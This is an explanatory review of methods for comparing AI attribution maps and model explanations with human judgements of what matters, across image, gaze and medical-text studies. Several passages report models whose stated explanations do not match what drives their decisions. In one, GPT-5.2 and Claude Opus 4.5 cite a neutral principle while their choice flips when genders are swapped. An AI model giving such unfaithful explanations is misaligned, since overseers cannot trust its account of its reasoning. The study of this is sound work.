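Bang and colleagues instead used ImageNet's boxes around labelled objects as the human maps. They scored 195 networks from the same library, with 1 million to 200 million parameters and accuracies spanning more than 25 percentage points. They computed gradient maps for every network and Grad-CAM maps for the 150 with convolutional layers.

Alignment scores were low for some highly accurate networks and high for some inaccurate ones. The ranking was similar under intersection over union and the pointing game. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks.

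They also tested whether well-aligned networks adapt better to new pictures. For each network, they fitted a simple classifier to the output of its second-to-last layer, using one example from each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs. The classifiers' accuracy did not correlate with the original networks' alignment scores.

This could mean that alignment does not predict how well a network generalises. But CIFAR-100 may also be a poor test, because most of its pictures show a single object with little background that could mislead a network. Either way, the experiment does not support using a high alignment score to predict performance on new data.

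### How much of the decline could come from the measurement?

The two groups' results are compatible because one group's human maps mark the parts of an object that people favour, while the other's mark the whole object with a box. Suppose one locomotive classifier relies on the cab and headlamps, another on the painted metal along the engine's side, and a third on the rails. ClickMe players favour the fronts of vehicles, so only the first classifier would match their map well. In the pointing game, the first two would score equally well against a box around the engine. The third might also score well, because the box could include the rails directly under the engine.

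Scoring the same networks against both kinds of human map (ClickMe and boxes), with the same attribution method, would help to show whether accurate networks have shifted from an object's most recognisable parts to its surface texture or to the background. A shift to texture would lower their ClickMe scores but might not lower their box scores. A shift to background outside the box should lower both.

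Gradient maps also work poorly on transformers, which would lower the scores of many recent networks. This can't explain the whole decline in the 2022 study, because only ten of the 84 networks were vision transformers. And ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored 22%, lower than ViT's 28.7%.

The attention-rollout result is a bigger problem because changing the attribution method raised ViT's raw correlation from about 0.19, which corresponds to its score of 28.7%, to 0.393. This increase of about 0.2 is twice the difference between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt. With the rollout map, the standard ViT would have matched people better than any of the 84 networks did with gradients.

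This shows that the choice of method could produce a decline as large as the one between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt. It doesn't show that the rollout map is right, and rollout barely distinguished two versions of ViT that behaved differently when pictures were partly hidden. Fel and colleagues found a real difference in behaviour between accurate networks and people, but it is still unknown how much of the fall in ClickMe scores reflects a change in what networks rely on. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several attribution methods and check each one with deletion tests.

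### Can people tell what newer models respond to?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied a related question using six vision transformers. Two had learned to classify labelled pictures, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were general-purpose models. The researchers broke each model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something specific, such as a traffic light. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture.

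The larger of the two classifiers scored 86 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while the general-purpose models scored 71 to 80. People's descriptions of the features also fitted the evidence less well for the general-purpose models. Neither measure correlated with how well the models performed on other tasks, but with only six models, the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

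This addresses a gap in the ClickMe comparisons. As *Sparks of Explainability* points out, attribution maps show which parts of an image influence a model but not what it detects there. However, this isn't a measure of importance alignment, because a feature can be easy to locate even if it responds to the rails instead of the locomotive.

### Four captioning models and 49 viewers

Researchers have also compared people's gaze with vision-language models, which produce text from pictures. Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models on the same data. Each had an encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next.

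The decoder assigns attention weights to the patches for each word, and averaging these weights over the caption gives a map. Christian and colleagues compared the maps with the gaze of the 49 students who had described the scenes or said what a person in them was paying attention to. Each transformer decoder has 32 attention heads, so they chose the head that best matched human gaze on some pictures and tested it on others.

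The models' alignment with human gaze reached 47% to 89% of the human ceiling. The decoder accounted for 43% of the variation in alignment and the encoder for 9%. The LSTM decoder matched gaze better than the transformer decoder with either encoder. But the transformer decoders were larger and had more layers, which may explain part of the difference.

The LSTMs' high scores also overstate how closely their attention matched viewers' gaze. Their attention was spread almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches, while viewers' gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. A rank correlation doesn't measure this difference. If a model gives the most-viewed patch 0.52% of its attention and the least-viewed patch 0.50%, with the others in the right order between them, it gets a perfect score.

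The next table compares the models with simpler maps and with two large pretrained models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. Values are percentages of the human ceiling. "Attention task" means saying what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The last two columns correct for people's tendency to look near the middle.

| Map | Attention task | Description | Attention task, corrected | Description, corrected |
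|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| ViT + LSTM | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| CNN + transformer | 74 | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| ViT + transformer | 57 | 47 | 52 | 36 |
| Average gaze on the other pictures | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
| Outlines of people | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |

For descriptions, a fixed map of where people usually look beat all four trained models. For the attention task, marking every person in the picture also beat them. After the correction, the four models still matched gaze better than chance, so they captured something about individual pictures. Of the large models, Molmo was about level with the best small model before the correction and clearly ahead after it, while Qwen3.5 stayed behind.

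Christian and colleagues varied the models' design, not their accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether more accurate captioning models attend to the regions people look at. The training objective may also matter. The researchers cite an eye-tracking study in which a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze when the model was trained on unlabelled images, but not when a model of the same design was trained to classify images.

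### The same scene with two goals

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models, like people, focus on different parts of an image depending on their goal. The study used 4,887 photographs with existing gaze recordings. Ten people had searched each photograph for an object, such as a bottle, and another ten had viewed it to prepare for a memory test.

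Zhang gave the same two goals to Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B, neither of which had any reported training on gaze data. The models listed the coordinates of places they would examine. Zhang combined 20 answers per picture into a map for each goal. The table shows the average correlations between Qwen's maps and people's gaze.

| Qwen's goal | People's goal | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
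| Search | Search | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Search | Memory | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Memory | Memory | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Memory | Search | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Qwen and Gemma both matched people more closely when the model and the people had the same goal. When the object is present, Qwen can get a high search score just by finding it. Pictures without the object are a stricter test because Qwen has to predict where a bottle would usually be.

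However, the models did not search as people do. In pictures without the object, the order in which they listed places matched the order of people's eye movements only slightly better than a random order did. Qwen often concluded that the object was missing before it named places where it might have been.

Zhang also built maps from the models' attention weights. These maps matched human gaze less well than the listed coordinates did, but they still matched it better when the goals were the same. Zhang chose the layers for the maps by comparing them with human gaze on 54 other pictures. The maps therefore show that some layers carry information about the goal, but not that the whole model attends as people do.

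### What gaze can show about reasons

Someone searching a kitchen for a bottle looks at the table because a bottle might be there. If they then answer "no bottle", the table is not a reason for that answer in the way that an engine is a reason for the label "locomotive". When a model lists the table, its output reflects where people keep bottles, which is useful for predicting where people will look. But Zhang asked the models only for a list of places, so the models made no separate decision that those places could explain.

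The captioning models did produce an answer, but their attention maps do not show what determined it. When a model writes that a man is paying attention to a red truck, its map may highlight the man because the model followed his gaze or because it highlights people in every picture. Outlines of people scored almost perfectly, so a model that always highlights people would match viewers very well.

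A poor match with viewers' gaze can be just as hard to interpret. People have to explore a scene by moving their eyes, and some of what they look at turns out to be irrelevant. A model receives all the patches at once, so it doesn't need to copy that exploration. To test whether the captioning model used the direction of the man's gaze, researchers could turn his head in the picture, leave the truck in place, and see whether the caption changes.

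## How can the match be tested in large language models?

Researchers can test the match in a large language model by editing its input and counting how often its decision changes, or by checking the explanation it writes for its answer. Both approaches work on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

Attribution maps are hard to apply to large language models. Gradient methods need the model's weights, which many companies keep private. Methods that remove words need only the outputs, but testing a 20,000-word patient record one word at a time would take 20,001 runs, and removing one mention of a diagnosis may have no effect if the record repeats it elsewhere. A model that writes 300 words also makes a choice at every word, so the researcher has to decide which choices the map should explain, whereas an image classifier's map explains a single score. Admoni and colleagues report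 that one comparison based on SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, so 10,000 examples would need about four weeks of computing.

### Two kinds of edit

An edit test starts from what people think should and should not affect a decision. Suppose a language model reads patients' messages and decides whether each patient needs to see a doctor. Putting the message in capital letters should not affect the decision. Replacing "my calf aches after a run" with "my chest hurts and the pain spreads to my arm" should. The researcher makes many edits of both kinds and calculates two rates:

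$$\text{needless-change rate} = \frac{\text{irrelevant edits after which the decision changed}}{\text{all irrelevant edits}}$$

$$\text{missed-change rate} = \frac{\text{decisive edits after which the decision stayed the same}}{\text{all decisive edits}}$$

Suppose 180 of 200 messages come from patients who need a doctor, and three models each judge 180 messages correctly. The researcher makes two edited copies of each message, one with an irrelevant edit and one with an edit that reverses the right answer.

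| Model | Accuracy | Needless changes | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on symptoms | 90% | 6 of 200 (3%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Relies on symptoms and tone | 90% | 48 of 200 (24%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Always answers "see a doctor" | 90% | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The third model has the best needless-change rate of the three, although it ignores the message completely. Its missed-change rate shows this failure, but that rate barely differs between the other two models. A researcher needs both rates to tell whether a model relies on things people reject and whether it ignores things people require.

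Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a decision can change without any edit. Running the unedited message a second time shows how often this happens. If 12% of decisions change after an edit and 5% change on a second run of the same text, the edit accounts for about 7 percentage points. A model that decided by coin toss would change half its decisions with or without an edit, so its corrected needless-change rate would be 0, but its missed-change rate of 50% would reveal the problem.

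The original and edited messages should also go into separate conversations, because a model may stick to its earlier answer if the conversation includes it. *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a study of how models allocate medical resources, adds one sentence to a case and compares the results with and without the earlier answer in the conversation.

Both kinds of edit go back to at least 2020. CheckList, a set of tests for language software by Ribeiro and colleagues, included "invariance tests", which make edits that should not change the answer, such as replacing the city name in a tweet about an airline. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year, which are test examples that experts have altered slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes.

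In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% with the added clauses, though this result may not hold for later models.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt confidently asserted someone else's opinion, but some irrelevant edits no longer affect newer models. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions using it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a "vanishing signal problem" with such tests, because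 they give no information about a model that ignores the hint. They report that Claude Opus 4 was already starting to ignore these hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other irrelevant details may still affect newer models, but researchers need less obvious edits to find them.

### Nine edits to patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how models respond to non-clinical changes in patients' messages. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, accompanied by summaries that GPT-4 wrote, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions for which the patient's sex matters.

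The researchers edited each message in nine ways. Some edits changed or removed the patient's gender, some made the wording more hesitant or more colourful, and the rest changed only the typing. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the original and edited messages. The researchers extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

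The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often decisions changed after an edit than when the same model answered the original message again.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
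| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Every edit affected the models' decisions about whether patients should manage at home. After an edit, the models were, on average, about 4 percentage points more likely to tell patients to look after themselves when clinicians had judged that they needed more care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because other errors became rarer, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

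Accuracy did fall in a separate test, where the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them based on medical licensing questions. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, and even extra spaces or capital letters lowered it by roughly that much.

These figures are needless-change rates for models released before 2025. Gourabathina and colleagues did not make decisive edits, so a model that sent every patient to a doctor would have scored perfectly.

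In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered the same three questions about 800 texts. For the patients' messages, the models almost never recommended managing the problem at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource.

The researchers concluded that edits to gender and style affect models more than they affect people. They used mutual information, which measures how well the decision before an edit predicts the decision after it. But mutual information is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, even though no edit changes its decision. The models' answers to two of the questions were nearly constant, so their scores on those questions had to be low no matter how stable the answers were. Counting changed decisions directly would have avoided this problem.

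The researchers did count changes for another kind of edit, in which GPT-4 turned written cases into dialogues between a doctor and a patient, then summarized the dialogues. The students changed their decisions about managing at home and about tests more often than the models did, by about 20 percentage points. Some of this difference may reflect disagreement between students, because no student saw two versions of the same case. The students may also have had good reason to decide differently, since GPT-4 may have left out or obscured clinical details.

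### Edits that change more than intended

If GPT-4 dropped a symptom from a summary, a changed decision could be a correct response to the new text. The same problem could affect the nine edits to patients' messages. Llama 3 rewrote the messages for the four edits to gender and wording, while simple text rules made the other five. Each of the four Llama 3 edits changed more decisions about managing at home than any of the rule-based edits. This may be because models respond more strongly to gender and tone than to typing, but Llama 3 may also have altered the content. The colourful versions, which had the largest effect, were 10% to 15% longer than the originals.

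Gourabathina and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the rewritten messages by hand. The results for capital letters are still the most convincing, because a program that puts a message in capitals cannot add or remove a symptom.

People may sometimes be wrong about which parts of an input are irrelevant. A patient who writes "I think it's maybe sort of chest pain" gives weaker evidence of chest pain than one who writes "I have chest pain". A doctor might reasonably respond differently to the two patients, so part of the 9.8 points for hesitant wording may be justified.

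Decisive edits are harder to make because someone has to know the right answer to the edited version. Suppose a patient reports chest pain and severe breathlessness. Deleting the chest pain should not change the decision, since breathlessness alone is enough reason to see a doctor. A researcher who had listed chest pain as decisive would count the model's correct answer as a missed change.

Edits can also produce cases that make no sense. A program that changes a patient's age from 72 to 27 may leave the word "retired" in place. When Mayne and colleagues used an earlier method to edit single concepts in breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. They instead used pairs of real records that differ in only a few features. This keeps every case plausible, but the researcher cannot choose exactly which fact changes, and a suitable pair may not exist.

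### Do explanations name the factors experts use?

A model's explanation is much easier to obtain than a set of good edits. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations against criteria that experts use. Its benchmark has seven tasks from astronomy, psychology and medicine, with 100 examples each.

For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and experts corrected it. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation:

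1. It splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. It removes claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the answer.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criteria they relate to.
4. It rates how well each group matches its criterion: 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.
5. Each claim receives the highest rating of any group it belongs to. Claims that were removed or match no criterion receive 0.

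The score is the average over all $n$ claims:

$$\text{T-FIX score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{k:\,c_i \in G_k} \text{rating}(G_k)$$

where $G_k$ is the group of claims related to criterion $k$. Suppose an explanation makes five claims about a patient: an age of 72, a fever, a fast heartbeat, slightly low blood pressure and a restless manner. The age is a complete match. The fever and the fast heartbeat together satisfy a criterion that requires at least two warning signs, so each gets 1. Low blood pressure gets 0.5 because the claim is vague, and restlessness gets 0. The score is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

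Havaldar and colleagues tested six models in January 2026. The table gives the average scores of three of them when they were prompted only for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Classifying supernovae and similar objects | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
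| Rating politeness | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Identifying emotions | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

All three models scored lower on the medical tasks than on the psychology tasks, and none scored highest on every task. Across the six models, the correlation between these scores and accuracy was mostly weak or insignificant. Havaldar and colleagues infer that high-performing models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning.

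The score measures only what an explanation mentions, so that inference goes too far. A model could predict sepsis from the hospital ward but earn a high score by writing about age and fever. Another could rely on the right signs and describe them badly. Havaldar and colleagues themselves distinguish agreement with experts from faithfulness.

The score also does not penalise omissions. An explanation that mentions only the patient's age would get 1, while one that covers all the important signs but adds an equal number of irrelevant remarks would get 0.5. This may partly explain why prompts that told models to question their own reasoning often lowered the score. With such a prompt, GPT-5.2 Pro's score on emotions fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

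To check the scoring, annotators reviewed the steps for 35 explanations and largely agreed with GPT-5-mini. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning trained by experts, and the experts reviewed only 10 to 20 claims per task. The ranking of models stayed much the same when other language models did the scoring.

### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words?

Admoni and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations are connected to the answers they are supposed to explain. Their main tests used multiple-choice questions and two Llama 3 models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. After each answer, the model wrote five explanations. The researchers used attribution methods to estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores measures what they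 call self-consistency.

In one example, a model chose "windy" as its answer to a question about sails, and the words "sails" and "windy" contributed most to that choice. An explanation that said wind fills the sails had a correlation of 0.25 with the answer, while one that emphasised calm seas had a correlation of 0.08.

On a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation between the larger model's answers and its explanations was 0.18 with LIME. The least consistent of the five explanations averaged 0.05 and the most consistent 0.32, so the match depended a good deal on which explanation the model wrote. It did not depend much on whether the answer was right, since average correlations for right and wrong answers differed by no more than about 0.01 on any of the four sets of questions.

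The size of the correlation depends heavily on the attribution method. With a version of integrated gradients, the average for the same model and questions was 0.42 instead of 0.18. Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement between the two methods' rankings as moderate, but the methods chose the same explanation as the most consistent of the five only about 20% of the time, which is what random choice would produce.

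They also trained the models to prefer explanations with higher correlations. For the larger model, the average correlation on the common-sense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. However, the gains mostly disappeared when measured with a different attribution method. The researchers argue that the models did not merely learn to exploit one method's quirks, because cosine similarity, a second way of comparing the scores, improved too. This is weak evidence, since the cosine similarity was computed from the same kind of attribution scores.

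Self-consistency does not measure whether a model relies on the input parts people expect. A model that relied on a patient's tone both to decide and to explain its decision would be perfectly consistent but poorly aligned with those expectations. The test also depends on attribution maps, so it is of little use for most commercial systems.

### Does an explanation help to predict the next decision?

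An observer can test a model's explanation without an attribution map by using the explanation to predict the model's answers to other inputs. If the explanation for ruling out heart disease is that the patient is young, an observer would expect a different answer for a much older patient who is otherwise the same.

People may make good predictions without using the explanation at all, simply because they know something about heart disease. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this difficulty, and also mentions earlier research in which people found explanations convincing whether or not they helped with prediction. Mayne and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

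$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If observers predict 70% of a model's decisions correctly without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 9/30, or 0.30. A value of 1 means observers predict perfectly with explanations, and a negative value means the explanations mislead them.

Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven public datasets into short descriptions. The tasks included predicting heart disease, predicting which employees would leave, and resolving dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Five language models, some of them from the 18, acted as observers.

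Explanations improved prediction for every model, with NSG ranging from 11% to 36.5%. NSG varied more by task, from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could predict. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limited NSG to about 78% for Qwen3-32B. The model's actual score was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

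A positive NSG might only mean that any sensible explanation for an answer helps observers guess the next answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
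| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, which suggests that it contains some information about how that model decides. But the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, so observers could have learned most of what they did from a plausible account by a model without access to the original model's reasoning. A high NSG shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, and only the small difference between the two columns suggests self-knowledge.

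Averages also hide misleading explanations. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model (7.7% for GPT-5.2), all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. On the income prediction task, these failures were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age than when they did not.

One failure did involve gender. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight, and its stated reason was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

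Someone who read only the first explanation would have seen a principle that many people accept and no mention of gender. Swapping the men and women is an irrelevant edit under that principle, but the decision changed. Mayne and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could have caused the switch in either model. Repeating both versions many times would show how often gender changes the answer.

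## What can a high or low score mean?

A low score may come from a fault in the model, in the attribution map or in the human importance map, and sometimes there is no fault at all. Suppose a locomotive classifier scores 20% in the pointing game because most of its maps peak in a strip along the bottom of the photograph. There are four possible explanations:

- The strip contains a spurious cue, such as the rails.
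- The maps are unfaithful, and the classifier relies on the engine after all.
- The human record is too narrow, because the annotators left out the wheels.
- The strip contains a useful signal that people don't know about.

Three tests help to tell these apart. The first replaces the strip with one from a photograph of another class.

| Explanation | Swap the strip | Train a model on the strip alone | Test on photographs from new sources |
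|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | Answers change | Better than chance | Accuracy falls if the cue's link to the label changes |
| Unfaithful map | Answers barely change | No bearing on the map | No bearing on the map |
| Human record too narrow | Answers change | Better than chance | Accuracy holds |
| Unknown useful signal | Answers change | Usually better than chance | Accuracy holds |

The last two rows look alike, so the developer also has to show people the strip and ask whether it contains a reason for the label. Annotators who forgot to include the wheels will now point to them. If people see nothing relevant, the strip may contain a signal they don't know about, or a spurious cue that the new sources share.

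### Checking the cue and the map

Swapping a suspected cue is a harsher test than removing it. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the AUC of the network that relied on the watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when half the dogs and half the cats had one, but only to 0.86 when none of the pictures did. AUC depends only on how the network ranks the pictures. Removing every watermark makes all the animals look more like cats, which leaves much of the ranking intact, but a watermark on a cat can move it above an unmarked dog in the ranking.

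If swapping the highlighted part barely changes the answers, the map is probably wrong. Clark and colleagues found two other signs of a wrong map. Their watermark always occupied the same place, so its presence was evidence for "dog" and its absence was evidence for "cat". A map of what the network had learned should have highlighted that place in both cases, but the maps gave it only average importance when the watermark was missing. The maps also gave watermarks much less importance when the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, which doesn't change what a picture shows.

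Deletion tests need a suitable baseline. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked pixels in ImageNet pictures and recorded how fast a VGG-16 network's accuracy fell. It fell faster when they masked random pixels than when they masked the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest. This doesn't mean random maps are better, because scattered holes probably disrupt the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a compact patch. A fairer baseline would mask random patches of the same size and shape.

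A map can also be right about a label's score but misleading about the decision. Wang and Wang trained a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 79.51% and a pointing-game score of 100%. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel so that it raised the scores of all ten digits by the same amount, $c$. The pointing-game score fell to 0%, but accuracy stayed exactly the same, because the extra amount cancels out when the classifier compares two digits:

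$$(S_7 + c) - (S_1 + c) = S_7 - S_1$$

Wang and Wang treat the new map as faithful and attribute the mismatch to the model. This interpretation is correct for the score of a single digit. But the pixel does not affect which digit the model predicts, so a developer who cares about the decision should compute the map for the difference between the two highest scores.

Sometimes the model and the attribution method both contribute to a low score. Zhou and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier and expected common words such as "the" and "of" to have SHAP scores between −0.05 and 0.05. Over a third of them fell outside that range. SHAP masks words, and the classifier rated the resulting ungrammatical sentences more negatively. Annotators would not mark words like "the" as reasons, so their large SHAP scores lower the alignment score. Testing the classifier on real ungrammatical reviews would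 show whether this sensitivity matters outside the attribution method.

### When the people are missing something

Scoring the same maps against several regions can show that the record of which parts people expect a model to use is too narrow, as it did for the three smile classifiers. Widening the region makes chance hits more likely. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers can instead correct people's expectations, for example by showing users that punctuation does affect a prediction.

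A useful signal that nobody knows about is harder to recognise. Baniecki and colleagues cite Makino and colleagues (2022), who found that networks and people treat different features of medical images as important. Baniecki and colleagues consider this difference desirable in many cases because people may learn from the model. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that an expert who has never heard of a pattern may reject a correct map.

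### An input that says nothing about the label

An input can improve a model's predictions without containing any information about the label. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe the simplest case. The label $y$ is either 1 or −1, input A is the label plus noise $n$, and input B is the noise alone:

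$$A = y + n, \qquad B = n, \qquad A - B = y$$

The best model subtracts B from A and is always right. Suppose people mark only A as important, since only A contains the label. Suppose also that the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table shows the results for gradient × input, which here gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

| Model uses | Accuracy | Pointing game |
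|---|---|---|
| A alone | 69% | 100% |
| B alone | 50% | 0% |
| A − B | 100% | 60% |

The perfect model's alignment score is only 10 points above a random choice between the two inputs. If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, A contributes 4 to the output and B contributes −3, so the map peaks on A. If the noise is −3, A contributes −2 and B contributes 3, so the map peaks on B. For a label of 1, the map peaks on B whenever the noise is below −0.5, which happens 40% of the time. The results for a label of −1 mirror these. A developer who chose the model with the higher alignment score would lose 31 points of accuracy.

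Real data contain suppressors too. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to detect whether the pressure is unusual.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through a similar example, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and on random noise $U$ with a standard deviation of 10:

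$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In one simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. A patient with a reading of 130 has about a 97% probability of diabetes after a light breakfast ($C = 30$), but only about 0.2% after a heavy one ($C = 90$), because the food explains the reading. Breakfast size alone doesn't help predict diabetes, but a model that ignored it would make many more mistakes. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give a large breakfast negative importance, which a reader could mistake for evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

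Wilming and colleagues prove that most of the methods they studied give importance to B when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. According to Haufe and colleagues, methods that do this include gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same problem in experiments. Deletion tests don't reveal this problem, because setting B to zero reduces the best model's accuracy from 100% to 69%.

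Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot reliably show whether a model is sound. If a hiring model relies on an applicant's gender, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of gender from another input. This is a strong objection to treating a low alignment score as proof of a fault. But it doesn't show that the map is unfaithful, since the best model in the example does depend on B. The mistake is to infer from this dependence that the model uses B as evidence for the label.

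Training a model on B alone helps to detect a suppressor, because the model will do no better than chance. But an input that is informative only in combination with another would give the same result. Suppose a train may leave only if two signal lamps match, and each lamp is independently on half the time. Neither lamp alone helps predict whether the train may leave, yet both are genuine reasons. Martin and Haufe make the general point that testing inputs one at a time misses information that only a combination contains. Here a developer could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the inputs are related, because A and B share the same noise while the lamps are independent.

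Some newer methods are designed to give suppressors no importance. The "pattern" approach for linear models scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B in the example. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* and report less false credit to suppressors on a benchmark. Martin and Haufe's method gives breakfast no importance, but the analyst has to supply a diagram of what causes what.

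These methods would raise the best model's pointing-game score to 100%, but they would hide its dependence on B. If the sensor that measures B failed and always returned zero, the model would get only 69% right, and a developer relying on the map would have had no warning. The newer methods therefore suit a developer who wants to know which inputs contain information about the label. The older maps are more informative about what the model depends on, as long as the developer doesn't count every unexpected input as a fault.

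### High scores for the wrong reason

A high score shows that the map and the human record overlap, but not that the model uses the overlapping parts as people would. A classifier that recognises apples only by their redness, an example from Bang and colleagues, scores perfectly if its maps always peak on the apple. A developer can detect this reliance on colour by editing inside the marked region. The classifier will fail if the developer recolours the apple green, and it may accept a red ball as an apple.

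The marked region may also be so large that almost any map hits it, as with the facial skin in the smile experiments. Comparing the model's score with the score of a random or centred map reveals this problem.

For text, the marked words may be the ones people expect while the answer depends on something else about them, such as their position. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied classifiers with two components, a selector that picks words from a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. But the selector can determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might pick words near the beginning for one label and near the end for another.

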